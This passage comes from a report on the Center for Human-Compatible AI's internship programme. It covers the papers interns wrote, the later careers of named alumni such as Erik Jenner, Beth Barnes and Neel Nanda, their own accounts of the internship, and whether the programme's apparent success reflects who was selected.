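The papers above mostly fit the claim about first authorship. Lindner is the first author of his paper, and Krasheninnikov, Farrugia-Roberts and Garber are joint first authors of theirs. Only *AssistanceZero* has a mentor as its sole first author.

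There is less evidence about workshops. The invariance paper and *AssistanceZero* both appeared at ICML itself rather than at a workshop. The clearest workshop example is "The Expertise Problem", by the intern Oliver Daniels-Koch and his mentor Rachel Freedman, about learning from several people with different expertise. Russell (2023), in *CHAI Progress Report May 2022*, lists it as a conference paper at NeurIPS 2022, another leading conference, but also reports that it won an award at a safety workshop there. He puts Freedman's name first, but his list is organised around CHAI's graduate students, so this may not be the order on the paper.

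Six papers are too few to show what happens to most projects, especially since projects that ended without a paper are much harder to find. Russell counts 32 papers by CHAI's student researchers between May 2022 and April 2023 but does not separate out the interns' work. The claim is plausible, because a workshop paper is a realistic goal for a stay of three or four months, whereas the invariance paper appeared at a conference two years after the internship. Confirming it would require a full list of intern projects, including those that produced nothing.

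## Where did former interns go, and how much did the internship matter?

Most former interns whose careers are documented still work on AI safety, whether at AI companies, research nonprofits or CHAI. The internship probably helped some of them, and the case is strongest for those who returned to Berkeley for a PhD. But many were already involved in AI safety when they arrived, and nobody seems to have compared interns with similar people who did not get a place.

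### Returning to CHAI

CHAI lists ten PhD students who started in 2022 or later, and at least four of them had been interns: Erik Jenner, Johannes Treutlein, Michelle Li and Julian Yocum. Stuart Russell became the adviser of all four.

Yocum's path is the best documented. He was studying physics and AI at MIT when he came to CHAI in 2023 to work with Justin Svegliato. In his *CV*, Yocum describes building a system in which AI agents playing Minecraft could offer each other contracts. He tested the agents in social dilemmas, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all of them lose if everyone does. With contracts, all the agents did better. Yocum was first author of a NeurIPS 2023 workshop paper on this work, which he continued in his master's research at MIT under one of his co-authors, Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Since starting his PhD in 2024, he has switched to studying how neural networks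 represent the world. He has also supervised undergraduate interns.

Jenner, a 2021 intern, worked with Adam Gleave on making reward functions easier to interpret. He began his PhD the following year and helped mentor later interns. In February 2025 he joined Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team, according to his MATS profile, *Erik Jenner*. He now works mostly on AI control, which aims to stop a model from doing serious harm even if its goals are wrong.

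During his internship, Treutlein studied whether cheap talk (messages that are free to send and not binding) helps agents cooperate with partners they have never trained with. He too started a PhD at CHAI in 2022, and since 2024 he has worked at Anthropic on alignment stress-testing, according to MATS's profile, *Johannes Treutlein*. CHAI still lists him and Jenner as PhD students.

Li took longer to return. She writes in *Michelle Li* that after her 2021 internship and her degree at MIT, she spent two years on the simulation team at Waymo, a self-driving car company. She started her PhD in 2024.

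Other interns came back as staff. Steven Wang, one of the earliest interns, had worked with Hadfield-Menell on inverse reward design. He became a research engineer at the centre and later left for a master's degree at ETH Zürich, as CHAI (2021) announced. Alex Turner returned as a research fellow in 2022, after his PhD at Oregon State University. He is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, according to MATS's profile, *Alex Turner*.

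### Companies, nonprofits and other universities

Jun Shern Chan had already worked on language model safety at New York University when he came to CHAI to study power-seeking in AI agents. His mentor was Dan Hendrycks, then a PhD student, who now directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. According to *Chan Jun Shern*, Chan did research at the nonprofit, apparently straight after CHAI, and then contract work for OpenAI's Preparedness team. He is now on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities. His move to the Center for AI Safety is one of the few cases where a mentor may have led directly to an intern's next position.

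The best-known former intern at a nonprofit is Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a Berkeley organisation that tests what AI models can do. Michael Chen works on AI policy at METR, according to his personal site, miclchen. He was previously a software engineer at the payments company Stripe. He is probably the same Michael Chen who worked with Scott Emmons at CHAI on training language models to understand ethical situations.

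Some interns went on to PhDs elsewhere. Chris Cundy, from the first two cohorts, joined Stanford's AI lab. Pavel Czempin worked with Gleave in 2021 on defending AI systems against opponents trained to make them fail. He later began a PhD at the University of Southern California and came back to CHAI for a second internship, this time with Rachel Freedman.

The present jobs of several other interns are unconfirmed, because CHAI's biographies describe only what they were doing at the time. Joe Benton was about to start a PhD in statistical machine learning at Oxford. David Lindner was a master's student in Zürich, and Stephen Casper was an undergraduate at Harvard. Henry Papadatos was finishing a master's degree in Lausanne and helping to write a newsletter on AI governance. CHAI still lists Alexandra Souly as a current intern, although her entry describes a master's degree that she began after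 leaving Microsoft in about 2022.

There is no documented case of a former intern leaving AI safety for good. The closest case is Rafael Albert, a 2021 intern who planned to do a trading internship at Jane Street, a finance firm, before graduate study in machine learning. Li and Chen both spent time at ordinary technology companies but later returned to the field. Some interns have very probably left permanently, but they would be hard to find, since someone who now works in banking has little reason to mention a summer at CHAI on a personal page.

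### Two careers in more detail

Barnes was concerned about humanity's long-term future before she came to CHAI. As a computer science student at Cambridge, she co-founded Future of Sentience, a student society that set up a group in the British Parliament to represent future generations. At CHAI in 2017 she worked on algorithms for inferring reward functions.

By January 2019 she had accepted a job at DeepMind. She worked there with the chief scientist on scaling laws, which describe how AI systems improve as developers use more data and computing power. She then moved to OpenAI, where she evaluated methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to judge. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposing sides and a person decides which is right. In episode 34 of his podcast AXRP, Filan (2024) mentions her work on debate and on evaluating the latest models.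 Before OpenAI released models that write code, she also checked them for signs of misalignment.

Her work at METR therefore seems to have grown out of her time at OpenAI much more than out of her CHAI project. Both concern safety, but the CHAI project was about how a machine learns what people want, while her work at METR is about measuring what a machine can do. METR's short biography, *Beth Barnes*, covers her time at DeepMind and OpenAI but leaves out CHAI. The omission is weak evidence about the internship's value, because people often leave early internships out of short biographies. CHAI may have helped her get the job at DeepMind, but she does not appear to have said so publicly.

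The link between the internship and later work is closer for Neel Nanda. While studying at Cambridge, he spent his summers interning in quantitative finance. He was choosing between a finance job and a master's degree in mathematics, but instead spent a year trying out AI safety. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit that had advised him, says he did three internships that year, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and CHAI. At Oxford he worked on the theory of reinforcement learning, and at DeepMind on learning from unreliable labels.

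Of Nanda's internships, only the one at CHAI, in 2021, was about interpretability, the field he later became known for. He and Daniel Filan investigated whether a neural network divides into clusters that people could study separately. He then joined Anthropic to work under Chris Olah on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms a trained network has learned. He left after a few months, did independent research and joined DeepMind in 2022. He says in *About Me* that he now runs DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team.

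Nanda's later research shares a goal with the CHAI project but takes a different approach. A network could divide neatly into clusters without anyone knowing what each one computes. In an interview with Filan (2023), Nanda said his newer work was almost entirely about understanding the finished network. He also thinks that when he chose Anthropic, he underestimated the value of a mentor like Olah and how much more exciting he found this work than other areas of machine learning.

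According to 80,000 Hours, the three internships helped Nanda see himself in a long-term research career. This is the most direct evidence that interning at CHAI influenced someone's career, though the other two internships were at different organisations. 80,000 Hours also has a reason to tell the story favourably, because it presents Nanda as someone its advice helped. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that he came to run the DeepMind team "by accident", after its leader unexpectedly stepped down.

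### What interns have said themselves

Matthew Rahtz, a 2018 intern whom CHAI lists as a research engineer at DeepMind, gave the most enthusiastic account. He described the internship as a rare experience that "makes you question beliefs you didn't realize were there to be questioned". His account shows that the internship could be very valuable, but CHAI chose to publish it in a notice congratulating its interns, so it doesn't show how often that was the case.

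Treutlein took part in another programme, MATS, in summer 2022, between his CHAI internship and his PhD. He worked there with Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI. He later wrote, "I feel like I have developed faster as a researcher since doing MATS," and praised its office space, its stipend and the people he met. MATS, like CHAI, has an interest in publishing praise, but his case shows that two programmes can easily count the same career as a success.

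Turner has been more critical, but of his own research rather than of CHAI. Around the time of his internship, he proposed that an AI system should do its task without greatly changing its ability to do other tasks. For example, a robot would be penalized for breaking a vase, even if nobody had mentioned vases, because it could no longer put flowers in it. In October 2024, on the blog he writes as turntrout, he remembered this work fondly but called the uses he had suggested for it "quaint". He had expected advanced AI to come from robotics and from agents competing in simulated games, but the systems that arrived had learned from language.

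Turner later worked on steering vectors, which change a language model's behaviour by adding numbers to its internal calculations. In an essay about his PhD, he regrets having spent too much effort trying to catch up with other thinkers. An internship alongside established researchers could encourage that habit, but he does not blame CHAI for it. No former intern is known to have criticised the internship itself.

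### Selection or effect?

CHAI's list of former interns cannot show how successful the programme has been. It names sixty people but leaves out Aaron Tucker, James Drain and Jordan Alexander, whom CHAI had named among its first interns. It also omits Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, who describes himself in *Chen Bo Calvin Zhang* as an intern working with Micah Carroll, and Tianyi Qiu, an intern according to Manifund's *Tianyi Alex*. More importantly, CHAI does not appear to track what happens to interns afterwards. Russell reported where four recent PhD graduates had gone in 2023, but CHAI seems to have published no such record for interns.

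Even a complete list of careers would not separate the internship's effect from the effect of who was selected. Before the internship, at least fourteen of the sixty had done safety research elsewhere or been active in a group concerned with AI safety, effective altruism or the long-term future. Charlie Griffin had started Oxford's student group on AI safety, Sergei Volodin had co-founded one in Lausanne, and Yocum had helped run MIT's for three years. Qiu, who is not among the sixty, had co-led the writing of a large survey of alignment research. Many of these people would probably have gone into the field without CHAI.

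Interns also tended to have impressive records in other fields. Benton, Lukas Berglund and Michał Mgeładze-Arciuch, for example, had all interned at Jane Street. Success after CHAI is harder to interpret. When Jenner started his PhD, he had a fellowship from Open Philanthropy and support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, according to the institute's *Erik Jenner*. Both could reflect ability he already had, but his research at CHAI may also have strengthened his applications.

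The internship could still plausibly change a career in several ways. It lets people try research for a few months before committing to a PhD, as Nanda's story illustrates. It can also lead to a first paper on AI, as it did for Yocum, whose only earlier publication was in physics. A mentor who has worked closely with someone can write a much more informative reference than a lecturer who has only marked their exams. This may help explain why so many of CHAI's recent PhD students are former interns, although the centre would want to admit people of their ability even if it had never met them.

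Contacts made during the internship may matter for years afterwards. Rohin Shah, who mentored Lindner and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov at CHAI, leads the Google DeepMind team that Jenner joined. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) invites anyone to apply and says the team is not looking for a single type of person. There is no evidence that a connection to CHAI helped anyone get a job on the team, but former interns would at least have found it easier to learn what the team does and whether they would suit it.

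Separating these influences from selection would require comparing former interns with equally promising applicants who did not get a place. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 70% of former interns work on AI safety five years after the internship. If 60% of the comparison group do too, the internship raised the share by 10 percentage points. If only 30% do, it raised the share by 40 points.

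CHAI is unusually well placed to make this comparison because it rejects some strong applicants mainly for lack of a suitable project. It could ask rejected applicants who passed the programming test and reached an interview what they did next. Mentors also prefer stronger candidates, so the comparison would make the internship look more effective than it is. Some rejected applicants would also have joined programmes such as MATS, so the result would show the internship's benefit over those alternatives rather than over doing nothing. Still, it would be far more informative than a list of successful alumni.

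No funder or survey appears to have published an assessment of the internship. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, recommended CHAI as one of four organisations working to protect the long-term future. By June 2022, the centre had also received nearly $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum. These donors evidently thought well of CHAI, but they were funding the whole centre. Open Philanthropy's grant was specifically for interns, and its probable increase in 2025 suggests that Open Philanthropy was satisfied with the programme. The published grant description explains what the money was for but doesn't cover what earlier interns had achieved.
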